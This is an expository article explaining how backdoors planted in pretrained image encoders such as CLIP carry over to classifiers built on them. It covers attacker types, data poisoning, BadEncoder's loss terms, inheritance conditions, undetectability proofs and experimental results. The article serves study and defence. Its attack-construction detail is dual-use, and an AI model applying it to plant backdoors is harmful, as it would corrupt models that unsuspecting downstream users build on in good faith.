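# How backdoors in pretrained image encoders pass to the models built on them

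## Pretrained encoders, their reuse, and what a backdoor in one means

An image encoder is a neural network that turns a picture into a fixed-length list of numbers, called an embedding. In the small version of DINOv2, an encoder from Meta, the list has 384 numbers. Pictures with similar content get similar embeddings, so the embeddings of two stop signs are closer together than those of a stop sign and a horse. Other software can then work from the embedding instead of the pixels. Developers who want to sort traffic signs, search a photo archive or let a chatbot answer questions about images seldom train an encoder themselves. They usually download a pretrained encoder, which somebody else has trained on a very large dataset, and build on it.

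A model built on a pretrained encoder, called a downstream model, depends on the encoder in ways its builder cannot easily inspect. Someone may have planted a backdoor in the encoder, a hidden response that has no effect until a chosen pattern appears in an image. Since 2021, security researchers have shown that classifiers and larger systems can inherit the backdoor even when their builders used clean data and made no mistakes. How reliably this happens depends a good deal on what the builder does with the encoder. The reported reliability also depends, more than one might expect, on how researchers measure it.

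### Why few organisations train their own

Training an encoder takes more computing power and data than most developers have. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, an image encoder and a text encoder that OpenAI trained together on 400 million captioned images. The largest vision transformer in the series (the transformer is the network design behind most current encoders) took 12 days to train on 256 graphics processors (GPUs), or about 74,000 GPU-hours. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025), which presents Meta's successor to DINOv2, reports 61,440 GPU-hours on a newer chip for one training run and roughly nine million for the whole project. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) describes encoders that Google DeepMind trained using a collection of 10 billion images and up to 2,048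 of Google's TPU chips.

The training data are also hard to get. OpenAI never released CLIP's training set, so most replications rely on the LAION collections of images and captions from the web, according to the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026). Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021) assembled the first of these, LAION-400M, as a community effort when no public dataset was large enough to train such a model from scratch. They used CLIP to decide which image-caption pairs to keep. A later version, LAION-5B, holds 5.85 billion pairs.

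Adapting an encoder takes far less computation than training one. *DINOv2* (2023) puts a single pretraining run at 22,000 GPU-hours, against 1,000 for fine-tuning on ImageNet, a standard collection of 1.28 million labelled photographs. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (Fergus, 2026) describes a chain of reuse. Meta trained DINOv2, a consortium of more than fifty French partners built a wildlife classifier named DeepFaune on it, and Fergus, at a university in Liverpool, fine-tuned DeepFaune to recognise 28 British classes, including red and grey squirrels. Fine-tuning on a tenth of his training images took about 22 minutes on one GPU and gave similar accuracy on unfamiliar pictures to using the full set. Conservation groups can download his model in turn. Of the factors he varied, switching to a newer base model, which other people had trained, brought the largest like-for-like gain on his main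 test.

### How contrastive training works

Developers mostly train these encoders without labels. In contrastive training, the most common method, the network learns to map related inputs close together and all other inputs further apart.

An encoder can be trained on images alone, without labels. The training software makes two altered copies of each picture in a batch, for example by random cropping and blurring. It then adjusts the encoder's weights so that copies of the same picture get similar embeddings and copies of different pictures get dissimilar ones. Since a crop of a dog's head and a crop of its back must get similar embeddings, training favours features that survive such changes, and these tend to be the features that matter for recognising things.

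CLIP applies the same idea to images and captions. Each batch contains $N$ pairs, and the two encoders produce an embedding for every image and every caption. Of the $N \times N$ possible combinations only $N$ are real. For image $i$, with embedding $u_i$, and captions with embeddings $v_1, \dots, v_N$, training minimises

$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(u_i, v_i)/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(u_i, v_k)/\tau)}$$

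Here $\mathrm{sim}$ is the cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the right caption among all those in the batch, and the temperature $\tau$ sets how strongly differences in similarity affect it. As an invented example, suppose a batch has four captions, $\tau$ is 0.1, and the image has similarity 0.3 to the right caption and 0.1 to each of the others. The fraction is then 0.71 and the loss 0.34. If training raises the right caption's similarity to 0.5, the fraction rises to 0.95 and the loss falls to about 0.05. *Better Safe than Sorry* (Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman, 2024) gives the full CLIP loss, which averages this term over all images and adds a corresponding term for matching each caption to the right image. When training uses only images, the second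 altered copy of the image replaces the caption.

Some encoders use a different loss. SigLIP 2 classifies each combination of image and text separately as a match or not. The DINO family uses no captions. Instead, one copy of the network receives part of an image and is trained to reproduce the embedding that another copy computes from the whole image.

The CLIP loss treats every image-caption pair in the data as correct, which matters for backdoors because no one reads all 400 million pairs before training. If the dataset pairs a picture of a cat with a caption about a plane, the loss pulls their embeddings together exactly as it would for a true pair.

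### Four ways of using a downloaded encoder

In linear probing, the user runs her own labelled images through the encoder, collects the embeddings, and trains a small classifier on them. Only the classifier's weights change, and the encoder stays frozen, exactly as she downloaded it. (Some experimenters use a small neural network instead of a linear classifier, but the encoder still doesn't change.) Frozen encoders are also common outside laboratory benchmarks. *Revisiting Birds Eye View Perception Models with Frozen Foundation Models* (2025) describes a perception system for driving that keeps DINOv2 frozen, because fine-tuning it would need significant computing power, and adds a single layer to shrink its output to the size the rest of the system expects. Freezing the encoder need not worsen results. Siméoni and colleagues report that a frozen DINOv3 set new records on 12 of 15 tasks with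 satellite and aerial images.

Zero-shot classification changes no weights, but it requires an image encoder paired with a text encoder, as in CLIP. The user writes a sentence for each class, such as "a photo of a stop sign", and the text encoder turns the sentences into embeddings. A new image is assigned the class whose sentence embedding is closest to its own. Radford and colleagues point out that this is a linear classifier whose weights come from the text encoder, so it differs from a linear probe mainly in getting its last layer from sentences instead of labelled examples. Their best model reached 76.2% on ImageNet without using any of its labelled training images, matching an early network trained on all of them. It did poorly on specialised material, including satellite images, tumours in lymph nodes and German traffic signs.

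Users with specialised material therefore often fine-tune the encoder by continuing to train it on their own images. Full fine-tuning updates every weight, so anything the downloaded encoder had learned, including a backdoor, may or may not survive. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of weights and leaves the rest unchanged. LoRA, the best-known method, adds small trainable matrices alongside the frozen weights. Prompt learning trains a few extra input vectors, which for CLIP can replace the hand-written wording of the class sentences. In one LoRA run in *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026), the user's training updated 2.54% of the parameters.

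The encoder can also become part of a vision-language model, a language model that takes images as well as text. The encoder computes embeddings for many small patches of the image, a connecting network converts them into a form the language model accepts, and the language model answers in words. The developer trains the connecting network and usually the language model. Some developers freeze the encoder, while others train it along with the rest. LLaVA-1.5, a much-studied open model, uses CLIP's encoder. Some recent models have no separate encoder, so a backdoor in an encoder is no threat to them. *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (2026) compares Google's Gemma 4 12B, which has no separate encoder, with Gemma 4 26B-A4B, which has one.

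### Backdoor, trigger and target class

Suppose a classifier sorts photographs of traffic signs into classes such as stop, yield, speed limit and priority road. An attacker chooses a trigger, such as a small white square in the bottom right corner of the picture, and a target class, such as priority road. A classifier with this backdoor still labels an ordinary stop sign correctly, so ordinary photographs don't reveal the backdoor. If the attacker adds the white square to a photograph of a stop, yield or speed limit sign, the classifier labels it priority road. A trigger can also be a faint pattern across the whole image or a slight deformation of it.

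An encoder has no classes, so an attacker changes its embeddings instead. The altered encoder gives any picture with the white square an embedding close to that of a priority-road sign. A classifier that somebody else later trains on the encoder in good faith then turns this embedding into a wrong label.

An adversarial perturbation can make an image classifier fail without any tampering with the model. It is a change to the image, often too small to see, computed to exploit weaknesses the model already has. In a backdoor attack, the attacker chooses a pattern, the trigger, and changes the model to respond to it. Testing the trigger on an untampered model distinguishes the two. Jia, Liu and Gong (2021) ran this test on traffic signs in *BadEncoder*. Their trigger, a white square, sent 2.79% of test images to the target class with a clean encoder and 98.64% with the altered one, so the tampering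 accounts for nearly all of the effect.

The distinction is less clear when the attacker optimises the trigger as well as the model. Before altering the encoder, Jin and colleagues compute a faint pattern that already pushes a set of simulated fine-tuned models towards the target class. Such a pattern might also have some effect on a clean model, and we can only measure how much by comparing against one.

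Targeted poisoning, as Carlini and Terzis (2021) use the term in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, is a related attack that plants examples to make a model misclassify one particular image. A backdoor, by contrast, has to work on any image that carries the trigger.

### Who could plant one

The provider that trains the encoder has the most power because it controls the data, the training procedure and the published weights. A dishonest provider can release a backdoored model.

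A third party can take a clean encoder, alter its weights and republish the copy, for instance on GitHub. This attacker may have none of the original training images and would then have to use others. The attacker also has to get people to download the copy when the original is available. Jia and colleagues say that their attack applies only to users who take an encoder from an untrusted source.

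The last attacker never handles the weights. He puts images with misleading captions on the web and waits for an honest organisation to collect them for its training set. He has no control over the training and can supply only a tiny share of the data. Carlini and Terzis estimate that matching the poisoning rates of earlier attacks would have required altering a million images in CLIP's dataset. They call this unrealistic and study attackers who alter 100 to 10,000 times fewer. Dataset builders filter what they scrape, and *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* lists checks for very short texts, damaged images, duplicates and potentially malicious content. Carlini and Terzis argue, however, that the cleaning applied to such data is meant to remove noise and was never intended as a security measure.

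None of the three attackers has access to the downstream user's images or any control over her training. Jia and colleagues, Carlini and Terzis, and Jin and colleagues all make this assumption, which separates inheritance from the older kind of backdoor attack, in which someone tampers with the classifier's own training. The attacker still needs some idea of what users will build. To make triggered images imitate a priority-road sign, he needs at least one picture of such a sign, known as a reference image, or captions that describe it. The attacker in *Poison-then-Hide* needs more, namely a small dataset that resembles the user's task, and the paper does not claim that the attack carries over to unrelated tasks.

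### How to read a success rate

Experimenters build a downstream model on the tampered encoder, take a set of test images, add the trigger and count. With $f$ for the downstream classifier, $x_i$ for a test image, $y_i$ for its true class, $\delta$ for the trigger, $t$ for the target class and $N$ for the number of test images, Jin and colleagues define the two main measures as

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\#\{i : f(x_i + \delta) = t\}}{N}$$

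$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{\#\{i : y_i \neq t,\; f(x_i) \neq t,\; f(x_i + \delta) = t\}}{\#\{i : y_i \neq t\}}$$

The attack success rate counts every triggered image that the classifier assigns to the target class, including images that actually show that class. The flip rate excludes those images and counts the rest only if the classifier assigned them to a different class before the trigger was added.

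An invented example shows how far the two can diverge. Suppose a test set has 1,000 traffic signs, of which 400 are priority-road signs, the target class. Without a trigger, the classifier labels all 400 correctly and mistakes 30 of the other 600 for priority-road signs. The table shows the results for three triggers: one that changes no predictions, one that moves 60 more predictions to the target class, and one that moves 540.

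| Effect of the trigger | Success rate, all images | Success rate, other classes only | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 5% | 0% |
| 60 images change | 49% | 15% | 10% |
| 540 images change | 97% | 95% | 90% |

A trigger with no effect scores 43% because priority-road signs are common in the test set. If they had made up only 2% of it and the rate of mistakes had stayed the same, the trigger would have scored about 7%.

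The middle column is included because some researchers compute a success rate only on images from other classes, as *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) does, but still call it the attack success rate. Two papers can therefore report different quantities under the same name, and comparing them means little until the reader has checked which images each paper counted.

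The inflation happens in real experiments. Jin and colleagues tested an older attack on Camelyon17, a set of tissue images with two classes, tumour and no tumour, and made "no tumour" the target. With one type of encoder, the attack had a success rate of 57.02%, which suggests a partly working backdoor, but a flip rate of just 1.89%.

Clean accuracy is the share of test images without the trigger that a model labels correctly. An attacker wants it to match the accuracy of a model built on the untampered encoder, since a user who noticed a drop would probably look for another encoder. A high success rate is therefore weak evidence of an effective attack if clean accuracy has fallen sharply.

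The remaining figure to look for is the untampered baseline, which is the success rate of the same trigger on the same test images when the classifier is built on a clean encoder. In Jia and colleagues' experiments with photographs of house numbers, the baseline was 37.53% for one encoder and 46.11% for another, which they attributed to the target digit being the most common one. Where a paper gives no baseline, chance is a rough substitute. *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking* (2026) compares attacks on a ten-class dataset with a chance level of about 10%. One of them, PoisonedEncoder, never rose above that level, and another reached 13% on one type of encoder and 39% on a different one. The baseline is needed even when a paper reports the flip rate, because a large patch may cover the part of the picture that matters and change the answer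 on any model, clean or not, and those changes count as flips if they land on the target class.

### What kinds of evidence there are

Some researchers studying inheritance have tried to explain analytically why a shifted embedding should affect a classifier that the attacker has never seen. Their conclusions are only as reliable as their assumptions about the encoder and the classifier.

Most of the evidence comes from controlled experiments. The researchers plant a backdoor themselves, build a downstream model in one of the four ways and measure how much of the backdoor carries over. These experiments can establish what an attacker with given access could achieve, but not how often anyone has tried.

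Researchers test defences on the same backdoors they made themselves, checking whether a detector finds them or a repair removes them. A good score applies only to the attacks the testers included, and an attacker who has read the paper can choose a different one.

Researchers can find out whether any of this has happened outside the laboratory only by examining released models, public datasets and model hubs. They have done much less of this than laboratory work, and a search that finds nothing is hard to interpret because a scan can miss kinds of backdoor it was not designed to find.

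## Why a downstream model inherits the backdoor: the analysis

If a stop sign with a white square on it gets exactly the same embedding as a priority-road sign, no classifier that works only from embeddings can tell the two apart, however carefully its owner trained it. An attacker usually gets the two embeddings close but not equal. For a linear classifier, a few lines of algebra show how close they must be for both signs to get the same label.

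### The inheritance condition

Suppose a classifier chooses between two classes, priority road and stop, by computing a score for each from the embedding and picking the higher one. Let $w$ be the weights for priority road minus the weights for stop, and $b$ the corresponding difference in offsets. The classifier labels an embedding $z$ as priority road when $w \cdot z + b > 0$.

Let $r$ be the embedding of the attacker's reference image, a picture of a priority-road sign, and $t$ the embedding of some picture with the trigger. Suppose the classifier labels the reference image correctly, with a margin $m = w \cdot r + b > 0$. For the triggered picture,

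$$w \cdot t + b = m + w \cdot (t - r) \ge m - |w|\,|t - r|$$

because moving an embedding by some distance can change the score by at most that distance times the length of $w$. The score stays positive, and the triggered picture gets the same label as the reference image, if

$$|t - r| < \frac{m}{|w|}$$

The right-hand side is the distance from $r$ to the decision boundary, the line or surface where the classifier is undecided. If a triggered embedding is closer to $r$ than the boundary is, it must lie on the same side of the boundary as $r$. With more than two classes, the condition must hold against each rival class.

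Many systems scale embeddings to length 1. Then $|t - r|^2 = 2 - 2\cos(t, r)$, so the condition becomes a threshold on cosine similarity. For an invented example in two dimensions, let $r = (0.8, 0.6)$, $w = (2, 1)$ and $b = -1.2$. The margin is $1.6 + 0.6 - 1.2 = 1.0$ and the length of $w$ is $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$, so the boundary is about 0.447 from $r$. The downstream model is guaranteed to inherit the backdoor if the cosine similarity between $t$ and $r$ exceeds $1 - 0.447^2/2 = 0.90$.

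| Triggered embedding $t$ | Cosine similarity to $r$ | Distance to $r$ | Guaranteed? | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.57, 0.82) | 0.95 | 0.32 | Yes | 0.77 |
| (0.36, 0.93) | 0.85 | 0.55 | No | 0.46 |
| (0, 1) | 0.60 | 0.89 | No | −0.20 |

The second embedding still gets the target label, although the condition does not guarantee it. The condition allows for a move straight towards the boundary, to the point (0.4, 0.4), but no embedding of length 1 can reach that point because its length is 0.57. In this example, the label does not change until the similarity falls below about 0.68, so failing the condition is only weak evidence that an attack will fail.

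### What the attacker has to know

The distance $|t - r|$ depends only on the encoder, while $m/|w|$ depends on the classifier too. An attacker who controls the encoder can therefore make the distance small without seeing the classifier's weights or training images. If the distance is small enough, the backdoor works on any linear classifier that gives the reference image the attacker's chosen label by some margin. The same argument holds for a small neural network if $|w|$ is replaced by the fastest rate at which the network's score can change with distance.

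Jia and colleagues train the encoder to move the embeddings of triggered images towards that of the reference image $r$, and to keep the embedding of $r$ near where the clean encoder put it. Without the second constraint, the embedding of $r$ could move out of the region that the user's classifier will assign to the target class.

The classifier gives a triggered image the same label it gives the reference image, even if that label is wrong. If it misclassifies the attacker's priority-road sign as a yield sign, it also labels triggered stop signs as yield signs, and the attack fails to produce the intended priority-road label.

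An attacker who uses no reference image has even less control over the label. In *Model Supply Chain Poisoning*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) examined NeuBA, an older attack that ties triggers to embeddings the attacker makes up in advance. They plotted these embeddings alongside those of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. None of the made-up embeddings fell among the dogs, but those of dog pictures from the web did, which supports using downloaded pictures as stand-ins for the user's data. Wang and colleagues define a successful backdoor as one that raises the similarity between triggered and target-class embeddings above a threshold, but they don't give the threshold a numerical value. For embeddings of length 1 and a linear classifier, the condition above shows that a threshold of $1 - m^2/(2|w|^2)$ is sufficient.

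### Zero-shot classifiers

The condition also applies to zero-shot classifiers, whose weights are text embeddings. If $v_p$ is the embedding of "a photo of a priority-road sign" and $v_s$ is the embedding of "a photo of a stop sign", then $w = v_p - v_s$ and there is no offset. The margin is the reference image's similarity to the first sentence minus its similarity to the second. The user trains nothing, so the attacker can estimate both similarities by guessing how the user will word the sentences.

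The condition for guaranteed inheritance can be much stricter here. As an invented example, suppose that the two sentences have a cosine similarity of 0.8, and that the reference image has a similarity of 0.30 to the right sentence and 0.22 to the wrong one. The margin is 0.08, the length of $w$ is 0.63, and inheritance is certain only if the similarity between $t$ and $r$ is above 0.992. The attack can succeed well below that threshold, since the triggered image only has to be slightly more similar to one sentence than to the other.

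The attacker can also skip the reference image and target the sentence's own embedding, replacing $r$ with $v_p$. The margin is then 0.2 and the threshold drops to 0.95. But this threshold applies to the similarity between a picture and a sentence, and in this example a genuine priority-road sign reaches only 0.30.

### When the encoder moves as well

Fine-tuning changes the encoder, so both embeddings move, to $r'$ and $t'$, and the user ends up with new weights $w'$ and a new margin $m'$ for the reference image. A movement that carries both embeddings in the same direction by the same amount leaves the distance between them unchanged. The damage comes from the difference between their movements, which we can call the drift, $D = |(t' - t) - (r' - r)|$. The backdoor is certain to survive if

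$$|t - r| + D < \frac{m'}{|w'|}$$

In the two-dimensional example, a triggered embedding with a similarity of 0.95 starts 0.316 from the reference. If the boundary is still 0.447 from the reference after fine-tuning, the triggered embedding can drift up to 0.13 further away and the backdoor will still work. Fine-tuning may also help the attacker, because training on real priority-road signs tends to move their embeddings further from the boundary, and the reference image's embedding probably moves with them.

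The same condition applies to parameter-efficient methods. LoRA does not change the downloaded weights, but it still changes the embeddings. Prompt learning on the text side of CLIP changes only $w$, so the drift is zero.

One might expect clean training data to correct the backdoor. The difficulty is that the training loss is a sum over the user's own images, and none of them carries the trigger. However badly the model treats triggered images, the loss is the same, so nothing in training pushes directly against the backdoor. Any effect on triggered images is a side effect of what the model learns about ordinary ones. For one small training step this side effect has a simple form. If $s$ is the triggered image's score for the target class minus that of a rival class, $L$ the loss on clean images, $\theta$ the model's weights and $\eta$ the step size, then

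$$\Delta s \approx -\eta\; \nabla_\theta s \cdot \nabla_\theta L$$

The two gradients measure how strongly each weight affects the triggered image's score and the clean loss, respectively. If the backdoor runs through units that are inactive on every image the user has, clean images give those units' weights no gradient, so the weights stay the same apart from any weight decay. If the backdoor runs through weights that ordinary recognition also uses, the product of the two gradients is generally not zero and can have either sign. Over thousands of steps, the resulting changes can erase a backdoor even if no training example contradicts it.

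Wang and colleagues argue that hand-made triggers such as a corner patch are prone to this kind of forgetting because nothing like them appears in the user's data. They therefore choose a faint pattern for which the clean encoder already gives triggered images embeddings similar to those of the target class. The user's own pictures of the target class may then help preserve the backdoor. They also claim that fine-tuning leaves this initial similarity unchanged because it does not come from the backdoor, but that is too strong, since fine-tuning changes the clean encoder's features too. The initial similarity leaves less for drift to undo, but the backdoor still works only if the inequality holds after fine-tuning.

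### What theorists have proved about inspection

Inspecting an encoder before building on it may not reveal a backdoor. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that some backdoors defeat every efficient inspection, meaning any whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. They consider black-box inspectors, who can only submit inputs and read the outputs, and white-box inspectors, who also have the weights and the training data. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) notes that hiding a backdoor from a white-box inspector is strictly harder, because that inspector can also run every black-box test. Anyone who downloads an encoder has its weights but rarely its training data.

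The black-box theorem covers every way of training a classifier and assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The attacker adds a component that reads part of each input as a digital signature on the rest, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The component overrides the model's output if the signature is valid and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Without the key, no efficient procedure can find even one input on which the original and backdoored models differ.

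Goldwasser and colleagues prove this for classifiers, but the component could also output the reference embedding. Then $t = r$, and every classifier that labels the reference image as the attacker wants inherits the backdoor. However, the component is visible in the weights, and Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) note in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* that white-box inspection finds it easily. The theorem is therefore more worrying for models behind a web service than for models that users download.

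Goldwasser and colleagues proved the white-box theorem for much simpler models. In a random Fourier features model, the single hidden layer has fixed random weights, and only the output layer is trained. The attacker trains honestly on the agreed data but draws the random weights from a distribution with a hidden periodic pattern. Adding a secret vector to any input then flips the sign of every hidden feature, which flips the classification. Distinguishing these weights from honest ones would require solving lattice problems on which post-quantum cryptography relies. A second construction, for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units (which pass positive values and output zero otherwise), assumes that sparse PCA is hard. This is the problem of detecting whether random data vary slightly more along one hidden direction with few non-zero coordinates.

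CLIP and DINOv3 have many layers, all of them trained, so neither construction covers them. Goldwasser and colleagues also left open whether their white-box backdoors can survive further training. They did prove that anyone can rewrite a network, by adding one layer, so that gradient descent on any loss leaves it unchanged. A whole encoder rewritten this way would be easy to notice, because fine-tuning would not change it.

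### Extensions towards real networks

Several later constructions come closer to the models people use. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends white-box undetectability to general networks by using obfuscation, a cryptographic method that makes a program unreadable without changing what it computes. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, object that the method is far from practical and that honestly trained models would also have to contain obfuscated programs. Image encoders on public hubs don't meet that condition, because they are ordinary weight files.

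Even an inspector with unlimited computing power has little chance of telling a model with Bogdanov and colleagues' own backdoor from an honestly trained one. The attacker plants a secret vector that can be added to any input while hardly changing the output. This meets the inheritance condition only in part. It gives two different pictures nearly the same embedding, but it does so by leaving each picture's embedding roughly where it was, whereas a trigger has to move pictures of every kind to one chosen point. The proof also requires whole-number inputs, a first layer of random weights that stays frozen during training, and later layers that neither stretch nor squeeze distances too much. Pixel values are whole numbers, but CLIP does not meet the first-layer requirement because its first layer is trained with the rest.

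Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, add a backdoor to trained image classifiers, including vision transformers. They search for a faint trigger that makes the unmodified encoder produce an embedding with a large component along a secret direction. They then alter the fully connected layers after the encoder so that this component raises the target class's score, and hide the alteration under random noise. If sparse PCA is hard, no efficient inspector can tell the altered classifier from a copy with only the noise added. Three existing detectors did little better than guessing, with a mean advantage of 0.12 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But a user who takes only the encoder and trains her own classifier would not inherit this backdoor, because she discards the altered layers.

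Eggen and colleagues criticise that proof for using the noisy copy as its comparison, since ordinary training would not produce such a model. Someone with the original file would also see immediately that the weights had changed, though not why. Their own attack alters only the output layer of a ResNet or vision transformer, and they conjecture, but do not prove, that it is undetectable. It has the same limitation for encoder reuse, because downstream models do not include the original output layer.

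### Defences that do not rely on finding the backdoor

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) treats defence as a game in which the attacker's method must work for a randomly chosen trigger. With unlimited computing power, defending a class of functions is exactly as hard as learning it. With realistic limits on computing power, defence is easier than learning, but it becomes impossible once the functions are rich enough to support obfuscation.

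A defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without knowing whether there is one. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a program that adds numbers but is wrong on 15% of inputs. To compute $x + y$ safely, the user picks a random number $u$, has the program compute $x + u$ and $y - u$, and then has it add the two results. Corrupting the answer for one particular pair does not help an attacker, because the program never receives that pair. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the majority answer makes errors rare. The paper proves similar results for prediction tasks in which the true labels are close to linear functions, polynomials or certain simple Boolean functions. Nobody has shown that recognising a stop sign from its pixels is a task of this kind, and there is no obvious way to work out what one photograph shows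 from a model's answers about random others.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) argues that any training procedure that plants a backdoor through labelled examples can also be used to learn the rule for which inputs trigger it. A defender who has the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can therefore run the same procedure to reconstruct that rule. The argument may also apply to misleading captions, which serve as labels, but Kaneko tested it only on language models. It assumes that the defender already has examples of triggered inputs, and it does not cover backdoors that an attacker, such as an encoder's provider, writes directly into the weights.

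### Margins and drifts in real encoders

The algebra alone is not enough to calculate the margin $m/|w|$ for a traffic-sign classifier built on CLIP, or the drift $D$ after a few hours of fine-tuning. The margin depends on the user's images and on which classes she includes, since a similar class, such as another diamond-shaped sign, brings the boundary nearer. The drift depends on the learning rate, the length of training, and how many weights the backdoor shares with ordinary recognition.

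Choudhary and colleagues checked a margin assumption on nine trained classifiers by comparing them with copies that had noise in their last layers. The copies agreed with the originals on between 97.17% and 99.97% of images, so most margins were large enough that the noise didn't change the prediction. But these classifiers were for small standard datasets and the noise was limited to the last layers, so the result doesn't show how far a reference image is from the boundary in an encoder like CLIP.

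Experiments usually measure the attack success rate. A rate of 98% means that 98% of the triggered embeddings are on the target class's side of the decision boundary. They may be far inside it or only just across, so a user cannot work out from the rate alone how much fine-tuning it would take to move them back.

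## Experiments with a frozen encoder and a newly trained classifier

The attack is easiest when the user freezes the encoder and trains only a classifier, because the encoder's embeddings can't change after the download. Jia and colleagues designed BadEncoder for this case in 2021. Several later attacks build on BadEncoder, and researchers still use it to test defences.

### The three loss terms

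The attacker begins with a clean encoder $f$ and changes its weights step by step to produce an altered encoder $f'$. He needs a trigger $e$, a reference image $x_r$ of the target class, and a set of unlabelled pictures, which Jia and colleagues call the shadow dataset. Let $x$ be a picture from the shadow dataset, $x \oplus e$ the same picture with the trigger added, and $s$ the cosine similarity. For one target class and one reference image, the three loss terms are

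$$L_0 = -\operatorname{mean}_x\; s\big(f'(x \oplus e),\, f'(x_r)\big)$$

$$L_1 = -\,s\big(f'(x_r),\, f(x_r)\big)$$

$$L_2 = -\operatorname{mean}_x\; s\big(f'(x),\, f(x)\big)$$

and the attacker minimises $L_0 + \lambda_1 L_1 + \lambda_2 L_2$, where the two constants set how much the second and third terms count.

Lowering $L_0$ moves the embeddings of triggered pictures closer to the reference image's embedding, which shortens the distance between $t$ and $r$ in the inheritance condition. The shadow pictures have only the trigger in common, so the encoder has to learn to respond to it whatever else a picture shows. $L_1$ keeps the reference image's embedding from changing. $L_2$ does the same for ordinary pictures, so that a classifier built on the altered encoder is about as accurate as one built on the original.

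Jia and colleagues removed each term in turn to see whether the attack needed it. They used an encoder pretrained on CIFAR10 and a classifier for photographs from STL10, a similar ten-class dataset. The target class was "truck".

| Loss terms used | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 76.18% | 99.73% |
| Without $L_0$ | 76.48% | 9.48% |
| Without $L_1$ | 75.85% | 59.15% |
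| Without $L_2$ | 50.08% | 9.09% |

The same trigger had a success rate of 10.38% with a clean encoder, so without $L_0$ there is no backdoor. It is less obvious why the attack fails without $L_2$, since that term doesn't involve the trigger. An encoder can minimise both $L_0$ and $L_1$ perfectly by giving every image the same embedding as the reference image, but a classifier could then not tell images apart. The drop in clean accuracy to 50.08% suggests that training moved partway towards this solution. Jia and colleagues report that the resulting classifier misclassified the reference image, so the attack failed.

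The success rate without $L_1$ was 59.15%, so the triggered pictures must have been spread across a decision boundary. If the encoder had mapped them all to a single point, the classifier would have given them all the same label, and the success rate would have been close to 0% or 100%.

### Results on small encoders

In their main experiments, Jia and colleagues trained ResNet18 encoders, which are small by current standards, on either CIFAR10 or STL10 with the image-only contrastive method, and planted a backdoor in each. They then trained new classifiers on other datasets, including GTSRB, which has 43 kinds of traffic sign, and SVHN, a collection of house numbers from Google Street View. Each classifier had two hidden layers, so this is not strictly linear probing. The trigger was a white square of 10 by 10 pixels, which covered about a tenth of each 32-by-32 image.

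| Encoder trained on | New classifier for | Success rate, clean encoder | Success rate, altered encoder | Accuracy, clean encoder | Accuracy, altered encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | Traffic signs | 2.79% | 98.64% | 81.84% | 82.27% |
| CIFAR10 | House numbers | 37.53% | 99.14% | 58.50% | 69.32% |
| CIFAR10 | STL10 photographs | 10.38% | 99.73% | 76.14% | 76.18% |
| STL10 | Traffic signs | 1.67% | 95.04% | 76.12% | 76.63% |
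| STL10 | House numbers | 46.11% | 97.64% | 55.35% | 65.59% |
| STL10 | CIFAR10 photographs | 12.30% | 98.51% | 86.77% | 86.55% |

CIFAR10 and STL10 share nine of their ten classes, so the rows for traffic signs and house numbers are better tests of whether a backdoor carries over to unfamiliar images. The high baselines for house numbers make those success rates harder to interpret. Jia and colleagues do not report the flip rate that Jin and colleagues use, but the baseline allows a rough correction. In the second row, the clean classifier gave 62.47% of triggered images a label other than the target. With the altered encoder, only 0.86% of images received another label. Even if all of those were among the 62.47%, the backdoor moved 98.6% of that group into the target class, so it is about as effective on house numbers as the success rate suggests.

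Jia and colleagues also measured clean accuracy on tasks the attacker had not targeted. In the 12 comparisons without house numbers, accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. For house numbers, it rose by 8.5 to 10.8 points. The researchers suspect that the extra training happened to improve the encoder's features for these pictures, many of which contain distracting digits at the sides. A user comparing accuracy would therefore have had no warning of the backdoor, and for house numbers would have preferred the tampered encoder.

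The attacker does not know how the user will train her classifier, but the training details seem to matter little. When Jia and colleagues varied the length of training, the learning rate and the size of the hidden layers, the attack's success rate stayed between 93.96% and 99.96%, with the lowest figure at the highest learning rate. This agrees with the algebra, in which the classifier affects the attack only through its margin around the reference image.

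### Three photographs of trucks

For every success rate in the table, the finished classifier labelled the reference image correctly. Jia and colleagues state this as an assumption, then examine what happens without it. They took three photographs of trucks from the internet, planted a backdoor with each one separately, and trained a classifier on each altered encoder.

The attack's success rate was 99.73% with the first photograph of a truck, 11.64% with the second and 0.23% with the third. The attacker modified the encoder in the same way each time, and clean accuracy stayed between 75% and 77%, but the classifier misclassified the second and third photographs. The attack's success therefore depended on how a classifier trained later would label a single photograph.

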